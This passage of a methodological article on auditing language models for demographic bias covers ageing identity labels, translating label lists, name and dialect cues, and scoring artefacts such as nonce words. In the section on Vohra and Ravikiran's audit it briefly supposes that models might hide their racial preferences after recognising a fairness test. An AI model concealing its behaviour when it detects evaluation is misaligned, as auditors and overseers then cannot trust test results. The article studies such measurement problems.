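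The −11 points for the stigmatising words still matter because an applicant may describe herself as handicapped, or a bank's old forms may use the word, and either could lead to someone being denied a loan. The bank could fix much of this problem by updating its forms, but that would not fix a gap that appears under accepted words.

Smith and colleagues found a case in which the two questions have different answers. They ran their sentences through a classifier that flags offensive messages. In the templates "I'm [a person of this kind]" and "I love [people of this kind]", it tended to flag derogatory terms such as "trailer trash", but also "gay" and "with a limb difference". It is defensible to flag "trailer trash" but a fault to flag someone for saying that he is gay, and an average over both kinds of term would obscure the difference.

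### How labels age

Accepted terms change over time. In *Changing Racial Labels From "Colored" to "Negro" to "Black" to "African American"* (1992), the survey researcher Tom Smith traced how the standard American term for Black people changed over more than a century. "Colored" dominated in the later 19th century, partly because it included people of mixed ancestry. Leaders such as Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois then promoted "Negro" as a stronger word, and by the 1930s it was the preferred term.

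The next change was much faster. In the 1960s, activists criticised "Negro" as a name imposed by white people and promoted "Black" instead. The share of national survey questions that used "Black" rose from 2.6% in 1965–69 to 84.1% in 1970–74, excluding early questions about "black power". In December 1988, a meeting of Black leaders in Chicago endorsed "African American", and newspapers adopted it within months. By 1991, "African American" and "Black" had roughly equal standing.

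All of these words were already in use. "African American" dates back to at least the late 1700s, but people's feelings about it changed. In 1963, both Black and white college students rated "black person" much less favourably than "Negro". A review panel that year would probably have kept "Negro" and tagged "black person" as dispreferred.

The result of a review also depends on who takes part and which answers the form offers. In a 1982 survey, 61% of Black Americans born after 1942 favoured "Black", compared with 40% of those born before 1933. When pollsters asked Black respondents to choose between "Black" and "African American" and included a "no preference" option, at least a plurality chose that option. A review form without it would make opinions look stronger than they are.

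*How we got here* (Zimman and Hayworth, 2020) found that labels for trans and non-trans people changed quickly. It analysed 99,791 uses of these labels, mostly from the 2000s, in four communities on the blogging site LiveJournal. In the largest community, for trans men, "transgendered" and "transsexual" declined while "trans" became more common. "Cis" first appeared there in 2003, and by about 2007 it had replaced "bio" and "genetic", as in "genetic male". "Non-binary" began to replace "genderqueer" in 2007 and 2008.

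Use of "genetic" began to decline around 2003–04 in the trans men's community but only around 2006–07 in the trans women's, which also showed no clear drop in "transsexual". The smaller communities supplied less data, so some of this difference may be noise. Still, an auditor who consulted only trans men in 2005 might have dropped a word that many trans women were still using.

Old labels remain in text long after people stop recommending them. *The New York Times* referred to African Americans as "colored" 103 times in 1980 and 31 times in 1985, according to the University of Arkansas' *Sociologists Study Evolution Of Name Identity Among Black Americans*. The word is also in the name of the NAACP, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. A count of how often "colored" appears in a model's training data would therefore mix current names with old news reports, and would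 be a poor measure of how people use the word now.

Tom Smith quotes the disability rights advocate Evan Kemp, who argued that any name for an ostracised group eventually comes to sound demeaning and needs replacing. If Kemp is right, label sets will need to be reviewed repeatedly.

### Comparing models from different years

An ageing list causes trouble when an auditor wants to know whether newer models are less biased. Suppose the bank tests a model from 2022 and one from 2026:

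| Label | 2022 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| "a cisgender applicant" (comparison group) | 82% | 82% |
| "a transgender applicant" | 76% | 78% |
| "a transsexual applicant" | 74% | 66% |

With both "transgender" and "transsexual" in the list, the average gap grows from −7 to −10 points, so the newer model looks worse. For "transgender" alone, the gap shrinks from −6 to −4. The newer model may have learned "transsexual" mostly from old medical writing and hostile posts, which could explain the difference.

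Updating the list between the two tests doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor used both labels in 2022 but only "transgender" in 2026, the gap would shrink from −7 to −4, and one of those three points would come from the change of list.

A better method is to keep a fixed core of a few labels per group, such as "Black", "blind" and "transgender", and use only these to compare years. The rest of the list can change as often as necessary to study current usage. When a core term falls out of favour, the auditor can test the old and new terms on the same model to see how much of any later change comes from the new word. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. The method works only if the auditor has stored a result for every label, because nobody can rerun the test once a company retires the model.

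Each release of the list also needs a version number and a record of what changed, when and why. Versions are easily mixed up, as HolisticBias shows. The original list has 594 terms, but in 2023 Costa-jussà and colleagues described one with more than 600 terms and 472,000 sentences. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2025) uses version 1.1 but describes it as having "nearly 600" terms and over 472,000 sentences, which seems to combine the old term count with the new sentence count.

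The Gender Census (2020), a yearly survey of the words people use for their gender, is an example of regular revision. Its organiser planned to remove one term from the tick-box list after about 2% of respondents chose it. The term also turned out to come largely from white anthropologists writing about non-Western societies. Respondents typed in 3,546 other identities, which could supply terms for the next list. A popularity cutoff is riskier in a bias audit, because it removes the words of small groups first. Low use is a good reason to leave a term out of the core, but not to delete it altogether.

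### A language model as reviewer

Reviews take time and burden the reviewers, so an auditor may want to use a language model instead. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) tested how disabled people judge such reviews. They had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters. Then 110 disabled participants marked ableist phrases (those that treat disabled people as lesser), explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers merged these answers into one "human" review per story, and GPT-4o produced its own review of each story. Over 100 other disabled people judged both kinds of review, believing all of them came from AI.

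Participants agreed with each reviewer's work 72.3% of the time on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% the human review and 32.7% neither. Participants liked the AI's clear and consistent style. The human reviews went deeper, but some participants found them wordy or noticed that a correction didn't match its explanation.

The comparison does not fully separate people's answers from a machine's, because GPT-4o drafted the summaries of participants' explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited. Merging several people's answers may have caused some of the inconsistency that participants disliked. All the participants had a degree and some training in diversity or disability, so other disabled people might have judged differently.

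Spotting problem words is the most relevant step for a label list. The human review scored slightly higher on this step in six of the seven stories, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. The AI did better on corrections in six of the seven, but it sometimes overcorrected by removing words that described who someone was, such as a mention of Deafness. One participant objected, "Quit taking away from what was meant to be descriptive." A model that does this to a label set could remove the words the audit is meant to test.

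The people who marked the stories often disagreed, with kappa scores ranging from 0.18 for mobility to 0.40 for intellectual and learning disabilities. A single confident answer from a model would not show this disagreement.

A model is therefore useful for a first pass, flagging doubtful terms and drafting alternatives, while members of the group make the decisions. The auditor should not use the model under test as the reviewer, since its suggestions might favour wording it handles well. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but better accuracy wouldn't settle which side to take in a real disagreement.

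### Translating the list

Costa-jussà and colleagues combined 118 HolisticBias terms with three templates to make 325 English sentences. Professional translators turned these into 20,459 sentences in 50 languages. The researchers left out terms that were always pejorative, specific to the United States ("Cuban-American"), rare ("affianced") or meaningless outside English ("blicket"). The researchers count 13 axes, but their list has no political terms or nonce words, so it covers only 11.

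The researchers chose 44 of the terms because they had led to the most toxic output in an earlier translation test, 45 because they translated unreliably, and only 29 at random. Results from this set therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary label goes wrong.

**Grammatical gender.** The English sentence "I'm an alcoholic" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but its Spanish translation uses either the masculine "un alcohólico" or the feminine "una alcohólica". The translators wrote a version for each gender where the language required it. The researchers then tested NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its output matched the human translations. From English into 26 languages, the output scored on average over 8 points lower against the feminine versions than against the masculine ones. The difference was 26.4 points for Arabic and 22.6 for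 Spanish. Accepting either version as correct raised the score by only 0.7 points over accepting the masculine version alone, so the model nearly always used the masculine. Some exceptions were due to stereotypes, such as "I'm a homemaker", which was translated in the feminine.

An auditor who translates the loan templates by machine may end up with mostly male applicants. A difference in results between "un solicitante ciego" (a blind male applicant) and "una solicitante" (a female applicant) would mix the effect of disability with that of gender. Auditors can avoid this by writing both the masculine and feminine forms and comparing labels only within the same gender.

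Grammatical gender doesn't always match a person's gender. "Persona" is feminine in Spanish even when it refers to a man, so "soy una persona rica" (I am a wealthy person) has no masculine version. The 2023 set included such sentences in its gender comparison, while Tan and colleagues used only sentences with both masculine and feminine versions. The gender gap remained, at about 12 points on a similar score across four languages, so words like "persona" can't explain it.

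**Missing equivalents.** Tan and colleagues translated 514 terms into seven languages. Of their 300,752 English sentences, only 152,720 had a counterpart in every language, so an audit limited to those would lose about half of the English sentences.

A term can also have a translation that means something slightly different. Several of the paper's examples have this problem:

| English | Translation | What the translation means |
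|---|---|---|
| "foreign-born" | French "étrangère" | Foreign, although a person born abroad may be a French citizen |
| "hard-of-hearing" | Spanish "con sordera" | With deafness |
| "working-class" | Spanish "trabajador" | Usually hard-working, when it describes a friend |

The first change could matter to a lender, and the last replaces the name of a social class with a compliment. Hindi script has no capital letters, so a Hindi translation loses the distinction between "Deaf" and "deaf". Having a second translator put each label back into English without seeing the original would catch most of these shifts.

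A word's connotations can differ between languages, so tags from an English list can't simply carry over to a translation. "Negro" is offensive in modern English but is the ordinary Spanish and Portuguese word for the colour black, and many Black activists in Brazil use it for themselves. Reviewers marked "handicapped" as dispreferred, but "handicapé" is a standard word in French. Tan and colleagues told translators to preserve each term's connotations, so an unpleasant English word should become an equally unpleasant one in the other language.

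That is hard to do from a dictionary. Both projects told translators to research terms in published sources rather than rely on personal experience, which could introduce their own biases. But dictionaries lag behind usage, and HolisticBias had recruited reviewers for their personal experience. It would be safer to also have members of each group review the terms in each language. Beuk and Spanakis did something similar for stereotypes by surveying LGBTQ+ Dutch speakers.

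Machine translation can add insults. Tan and colleagues found that up to 1.7% of NLLB-200's translations contained offensive words absent from both the source and the human translation. With a separate classifier, the figure was up to 2.3%. For translations out of English, the problem was worst on the ability axis. If the machine translation of a disability label in the bank contained an insult, every prompt with that label would repeat it, and the audit would measure the model's reaction to the insult.

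## Naming a group or hinting at it

Few loan applicants state their race, but almost all give a name, and many write a few sentences in their own style. An auditor can state a group in the prompt or hint at it through details such as a name or writing style. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explicit audits, which state the identity, from implicit ones, which vary only details that correlate with it.

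### What else a cue signals

| Cue | Example | What else it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "User is a Black male" | That the user wants an answer tailored to the group |
| First name | "User name is Tyrone" | Class, age, religion, foreignness |
| Dialect | "I been having tremors for a week" | Region, class, informality |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat about a Cadillac | Interests, mood, education |
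| Habit or trait | "Person A prays namaz" | How devout the person is |

In the classic name-based audit, which Young and Matthews cite, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with identical résumés and Black-sounding names. Names are short and realistic but ambiguous. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Jean, which is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

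Choosing the most distinctive names can make this worse. One of the three lists that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Avrohom, Yitzchok and Kacper as white men's names and Mamadou and Ibrahima as Black men's names, so comparing them mixes race with religion and immigrant background. Another list's names for Black women include Bessie, Hattie and Mamie, which suggest someone born long ago.

A name's age and popularity can affect a model's answers more than the race it suggests. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a school reunion. Across 300,000 answers, the order of the names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. An audit whose Black names are older or rarer than its white names may therefore measure the effect of age or rarity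 instead of race.

Some groups have no usable hint. Vedula and colleagues took 140 candidate traits from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and asked 110 people which group each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people agreed, such as wrinkles for old age. They kept no trait for race, not even blue eyes for white people, and none for non-binary or British people. Names also don't identify non-binary people or reveal a disability, and they are a poor guide to income. A name's popularity in a given decade is a weak signal of age.

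Hinting at a group can produce more bias than naming it. Vedula and colleagues tested 11 models on questions that couldn't be answered from the text provided, and in the openly downloadable models the bias was over six times higher with hints than with labels. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the prompt said "Muslim" or "Mohammed" but gave a stereotyped answer when the prompt described a person who prays five times a day. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a similar finding by Bai and colleagues that GPT-4 showed little bias on explicit tests but significant bias on implicit ones.

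The sixfold difference may overstate the effect of hinting. Some hints are close to labels; for example, "is homeless" plainly describes poverty. The explicit questions also come largely from BBQ, which has been public since 2022, so models may have learned to handle them.

### The same group under four cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for one group lead to the same conclusion. They prepared 14,440 questions in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone has broken the law. They added cues for Black and white men and women, then gave 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

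The cues were first names, stated labels and past conversations from two collections of real chats. Race alone had a fourth cue, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into AAVE, and a native speaker checked all 546 building blocks and corrected two. Names account for about 8.7 million prompts and dialect for only 14,440.

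For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts from one cue with those from another. A correlation of 1 means the two cues shift the answers in the same pattern across questions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two lists of names | 0.99 |
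| Same race, two collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white, same cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to signal. The pattern barely changed when a white name replaced a Black one, but it changed a great deal when the cue was a dialect instead of a name.

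The calculation exaggerates this contrast, however, because every shift subtracts the same few uncued answers. There are only three per question for two of the models and one for GPT-5.2. If the model happens to answer "no" without a cue, the shifts for every cue rise together. Even if no cue had any effect, two name lists would correlate at nearly 1, because the names for each race average over 100 versions of every question and so add little random error of their own. Dialect has as few answers as the baseline, so its correlation with names would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The observed correlation for dialect is below 0.71, and the one for conversations is well below the 1 that chance alone would give, so the cues do seem to differ. But the correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 are weak evidence that the name lists agree or that race hardly matters.

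Comparing outcomes avoids this problem. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by that for white users, separately for each cue, model and task. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues indicated bias in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. These gaps are small, and no ratio for race was more than 8% from equality, but an auditor could have reported a bias in either direction depending on the cue.

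An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the most common verdict in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The paper says these audits get the direction wrong, which seems too strong. In two combinations, five of eight results disagreed with the supposed majority. This suggests that "no clear difference" counted as a third verdict and that some of the disagreements are between finding a gap and finding none.

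### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that hints are faint. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black":

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
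| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversations | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The other reason is that a cue changes the text in ways unrelated to race. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet it recommended salaries 8% lower when the question was in that dialect, possibly because of the informal style. Including past conversations made the prompts several times longer and raised their reading level by about five school grades, while AAVE lowered it slightly. For GPT-5.2, each extra grade of reading level was associated with a recommended salary $254 lower. A guess that the user was Black was associated with a salary $1,239 higher, while a cue intended to signal a Black user was associated with one only $238 higher.

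The OLMo result supports the claim that the model recommends lower salaries to people who write in AAVE. That harms many Black users whatever the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model would do the same to a Black user who writes in standard English. The same concern applies to other dialect studies. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, and Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on discrimination against speakers of German dialects. Standard English isn't a specifically white dialect, so a test with another informal variety, such as Appalachian English, would help separate the effect of race from that of informality.

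To estimate the effect on real people, the auditor also needs to know how often they send each signal. Suppose the bank's model approves Black applicants 6 points less often than white ones when the prompt states their race, 1 point less often when it gives only a name, and a further 9 points less often when they write in AAVE. The bank's form asks for a name and a short statement but not race, and a fifth of Black applicants write the statement in AAVE. If the effects add up, the average gap is

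1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 points

The 6-point gap describes a prompt that this bank never sends.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found similar disagreement between six cues across seven models, and they also tested age. Their correlations between cues are higher, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they compared the answers themselves. Answers to different questions vary so much that any two cues will look alike on this measure. They also counted how many of 24 combinations of task and axis showed a significant difference between groups. A name in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) gave one, real past conversations gave nine, and a label in the user's message gave 20. Older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model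 may treat a stated identity as a request for a tailored answer. If so, audits that use labels will overstate the gaps that most users experience.

### An audit in which names made little difference

Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names. They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases and tried 40 names on each, five for every combination of four races and two genders. In all, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether the same would happen with job applications, credit files and emergency cases.

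The earlier result did not carry over. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Models shortlisted Black-named job applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white-named ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2), but rated them 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale.

A null result means little if the audit could not have detected a gap. The researchers therefore gave the models four kinds of ranking task, each with four applications:

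| Applications | What the names or details did | Share of tied rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Names signalled four races | 100% |
| Identical | Only a hobby or neighbourhood varied | 100% |
| Varying in quality | Names signalled four races | 0% |
| Varying in quality | Names came from one group, split into made-up groups | 0% |

The instructions allowed ties, and models tied otherwise identical applications whether they differed by race or by hobby. The ties between races are therefore weak evidence that a model is fair, or that it is hiding its preferences because it has spotted a test. When asked what the request was for, models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in both cases. Only the applications of varying quality could reveal a racial preference in the rankings. The made-up groups served as a placebo, since any gap between them is a false positive.

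Vohra and Ravikiran also added gaps of known size to the emergency rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the aid study was only 0.067 places, so these tests don't show that the audit could detect a penalty that small. Additional hiring rankings narrowed the uncertainty enough to rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. In lending and emergency care, a penalty as large as the one in the aid study remains possible.

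The order of the applications had at least as much influence as the names. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data aren't enough to establish which effect is really larger.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not check whether the models connected the names with the intended groups. The names come from a database by Elder and Hayes. In a test by Tonneau and colleagues, first names from the same database led GPT-5.2 to guess "Black" only 8.6% of the time. That test used a different model and task, but the researchers' null result may be partly due to the names being too faint a signal.

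### Audits that found a gap

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a stronger cue and checked it. They made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changing the name, title and pronouns to suggest a race and gender. When asked to identify the applicant's race and gender, the models gave the intended answers more than 90% of the time in most cases. The eight models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, generally rated women moderately above men and minority candidates moderately above white ones. These models are much older than those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so the stronger cue may not fully explain the different result. Vohra and Ravikiran also cite earlier audits that conflict even with the same one-at-a-time design, some finding favouritism towards minority applicants and others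 finding penalties.

Gaebler and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications. Selection rates by group hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text. Young and Matthews cite a similar finding for résumés across nine openly downloadable models. A model that never receives names would pass any audit that varies only names, but it could still treat groups differently because of the rest of the text.

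In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) compared giving models a name and a stated gender with giving them a name alone. He had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations such as a mortgage application or a promotion. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. Models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when a line stated each person's gender, and 54.1% when he deleted that line but left the names. The women's lead therefore shrank by about a third, from 12.8 to 8.2 percentage points.

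A very small disadvantage for white candidates disappeared once the ethnicity line was removed. This is weaker evidence for masking than it seems, because Rozado used the 200 most common names in each group. Black and white Americans share many common names, so the names may have revealed little. When being chosen was bad, as in a layoff or eviction, the gender gap nearly vanished, with men chosen 51.3% of the time. Candidate order mattered here too, as models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time in the favourable situations.

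Rozado made the models pick one person, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a visible gap. Vohra and Ravikiran object that forcing a choice between identical applications measures little except the effect of their order. Rozado's documents differed from each other, so this objection doesn't explain his result.

### Names in ChatGPT's memory

A user's name can also change the help a chatbot gives. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT requests with different stored names. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually through its memory feature. One request was for five simple projects for "ece". With the name Anthony, the model nearly always suggested electrical and computer engineering projects, while with Ashley it suggested early childhood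 education projects about half the time.

Such a difference can arise by chance, so the researchers used a net score:

score = share of response pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

If both names were equally likely to get either kind of project, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit its reverse, so the score would be zero. GPT-4o judged the pairs without being shown which response went with which name. It had labeled almost any difference harmful when it was shown this.

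For GPT-4o mini, the score for gender averaged less than 1% in every area of use. Story writing was among the worst tasks. Reinforcement learning after the initial training had greatly reduced the bias. The researchers found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race. The results on racial stereotypes are less certain because GPT-4o's judgements correlated less with people's, at 0.67 for Black and white users and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users, compared with 0.86 for gender. The study can't detect bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, since only the name changed.

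### Guessing from questions and topics

A model may also assign the writer to a group when the prompt contains no deliberate cue. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would guess a writer's gender, race, income, location and education from 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses leaned heavily towards men, white people, city dwellers, and people with high incomes and a good education.

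In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 labelled nearly all uncued users white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". The models guessed only when asked, as in the test by Hari and colleagues, but an unlabelled applicant may still serve as a white comparison group for one model and a neutral one for another.

Real conversations contain more clues, but models make poor use of them. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to infer seven characteristics of users from their chats. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

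The topic of a conversation influenced later advice more than the user's demographic group did. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, health, law and other matters to the end of real chats and gave them to three models. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $342, but individual conversations could change a recommendation by up to $20,000. Recommended salaries tended to be higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after those about budgets or job hunting.

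Groups differ in what they discuss, which can affect the recommendations they receive. Younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps to explain their slightly lower salary recommendations. Including topic in the analysis reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 15%, so topic accounts for only part of the group differences. Comparing only conversations on the same topic removes this part of the gap. That is right for testing whether a model reacts to a group's style of writing, but an estimate of what young users receive should include their usual topics.

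### Which cues to combine

A sensible minimum is to test one stated label and one cue that occurs in real use. The label gives a clear signal and works for every demographic axis, and the cue shows whether a gap between groups is likely to affect real people.

| Axis or group | Label | Cue to add |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (men and women) | "a woman" | First names, titles and pronouns |
| Race | "a Black applicant" | Distinctive names matched for age and popularity, and dialect if applicants write freely |
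| Age | "a 70-year-old applicant" | A graduation year, if the form includes one |
| Religion | "a Muslim applicant" | A practice, such as daily prayer |
| Disability or non-binary identity | "a blind applicant", "a non-binary applicant" | No general hint, so vary the wording of the label |

For race, adding a second kind of cue is usually more useful than adding a second list of names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The auditor should also rotate the order of candidates and include a placebo, such as a comparison between two sets of names from the same group.

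In a separate session, the auditor should ask the model which group each hint suggests. Suppose the bank finds a gap when prompts say "a Black applicant" but none when they use names instead. If the model usually identifies the names as Black, it may be reacting to the stated label. If it rarely does, the names have not tested its treatment of Black applicants, and the bank needs a stronger hint before drawing a conclusion.

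## How the wording of labels changes the score

Labels such as "elderly", "pan" and "wheelchair-user" differ in frequency, length, tone and grammar, as well as in the groups they name. Any of these wording differences can change a score, and in the results the change looks like bias against the group.

### Two scores from HolisticBias

Smith and colleagues used two scores with their long label set that make the problem easy to see. The first, which gave the earlier GPT-2 results for disability and nationality, is called Likelihood Bias:

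Likelihood Bias = (pairs of labels with significantly different perplexity) / (all pairs of labels on the axis)

They use the Mann–Whitney U test to decide whether a pair differs. The test compares every sentence containing one label with every sentence containing the other and counts how often the first has the higher perplexity. If the two labels are equally easy for the model to predict, that happens about half the time. An axis with ten labels has 45 pairs, so 18 significant differences would give a score of 40%. The score doesn't reflect the size or direction of each difference. It also tends to rise with the number of sentences, because a large sample makes even tiny differences significant.

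Full Gen Bias measures how much the style of a chatbot's replies varies from label to label. A classifier gives each reply a probability for each of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "confused". The researchers average these probabilities for each label within each template, then calculate

Full Gen Bias = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₛ Varₗ(pₜₗₛ)

where pₜₗₛ is the average probability of style s in replies to label l in template t, Varₗ is the variance across labels, and T is the number of templates. Suppose replies to half the labels have a 10% probability of being sympathetic, replies to the other half have a 2% probability, and nothing else differs much. The variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, which the paper would report as 1.6 because it multiplies the scores by 1,000.

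Both formulas compare labels, and neither uses any information about which labels name the same group.

### Scores for words that name no one

The eight nonce words in HolisticBias, such as "blicket" and "tulver", show how much this matters. Nobody is a blicket, so a difference between "blicket" and "tulver" can't be bias against a group. Yet the nonce words got substantial scores:

| Axis | RoBERTa, "[people of this kind] are people" | RoBERTa, "[a person of this kind] is a person" | BlenderBot 2.0, reply style | DialoGPT, reply style |
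|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60% | 59% | 9.59 | 3.81 |
| Nonce words | 57% | 25% | 5.46 | 2.11 |
| Nationality | 39% | 28% | 3.74 | 3.44 |
| Age | 32% | 26% | 4.28 | 2.31 |

RoBERTa is a 2019 model that fills in hidden words, so it has no ordinary perplexity. The researchers instead hid each piece of the label and its noun in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden pieces.

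An auditor who ranked the axes by the first column would conclude that RoBERTa distinguishes more sharply between made-up groups than between nationalities. BlenderBot's replies also varied more across nonce words than across ages or nationalities. These scores depend on the words as well as the groups, so a nationality score of 39% or 3.74 doesn't by itself show how much of the variation is due to nationality.

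The nonce results don't show that the other scores are meaningless. Eight words make only 28 pairs, so the 57% comes from 16 pairs and the 25% from seven. In DialoGPT, the nonce words scored lowest of the 13 axes. The nonce score also isn't a fixed level of noise that can be subtracted from the others, because unfamiliar words like "blicket" disrupt a model's predictions in a way that familiar words like "Korean" don't.

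The study's offensiveness classifier gave a similar result. It rated sentences expressing love for "fitch" or "tannin" people, two words from the nonce list that don't describe people, about 75% likely to be offensive. It gave the same rating when the sentence was about people "with a limb difference". So the high rating for limb differences may come partly from the phrase being unusual, and not only from an association between disability and insults.

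Nonce words can also help test a method for reducing bias. Smith and colleagues trained BlenderBot to reply in a more uniform style, and its bias score fell by 27% for religion and 26% for age. It also fell by 29% for nonce words, which name no real group, so some of the improvement for real groups may only reflect more uniform replies.

These 2022 results come from models that are now obsolete, and current models recognize far more words. Bellibatlu and colleagues used an invented nationality for the same purpose in their 2026 clinical audit, but their pilot was too small to establish how newer models behave. Better evidence that explicit wording still matters comes from *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). All seven models it tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, associated a Dutch street slang to some extent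 with names common among people with a migration background. When the prompt also named the language varieties and the ethnic categories, the bias scores rose, and for the larger models they approached the maximum of 1. The names still came from the same two groups, so the added words caused the rise.

### Length, rarity and double meanings

Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, and this can change perplexity in an unexpected direction. Suppose a sentence has four tokens besides the label, each with a probability of 1 in 10. A one-token label with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives

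perplexity = (10⁴ × 10³)^(1/5) = 25

A rarer label has three tokens. The first also has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the other two are easy to guess once the model has seen the first, so each has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is now

(10⁴ × 10³ / 0.9²)^(1/7) = 10

The sentence with the longer label is less probable overall but has a much lower perplexity, because the two easily predicted tokens lower the average loss per token. When Smith and colleagues listed the labels with the highest and lowest perplexity on each axis, they compared only labels with the same number of tokens, which avoids this problem.

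**Rarity.** They also counted how often each one-word label appeared in a sample of 10 million examples from BlenderBot's training data. Few labels were both common in the data and likely to produce a confused reply. BlenderBot used the phrase "what is a" in 9.6% of its replies to the 20 labels on the gender, religion and sexual orientation axes that most affected its style, and "never heard of" in 4.7%. A chatbot that doesn't know the word a user has chosen for themselves does harm, but this fault is different from hostility and needs a different remedy.

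The exceptions were "pan", "ace" and "poly", which were common but which the model still handled poorly. A word count for "ace" includes playing cards and tennis serves, so it overstates how often the word appears in the training data as a term for asexual people. The count also ignored capitalization, so it combined "Deaf" and "deaf". For ambiguous labels, counting a phrase such as "ace people" or "I'm pan" works better. An auditor can also test the full word alongside the short one, as with "pansexual" and "pan" in the PRIDE results.

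The rarity of a label doesn't explain every gap in scores. BlenderBot's replies tended to express more curiosity and confusion about gender labels than about body type labels, regardless of how common the labels were. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, with 98 sentence templates and found 32 significant associations between patient groups and words such as "agitated". Of these, 21 ran against the frequency patterns in the corpus, including 12 of the 15 associations for Black patients. The model is old and specialised, and some of the 32 findings may be due to chance, but the study is a good reason not to dismiss a gap merely because one label is rarer than another.

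### Labels that contain a judgement

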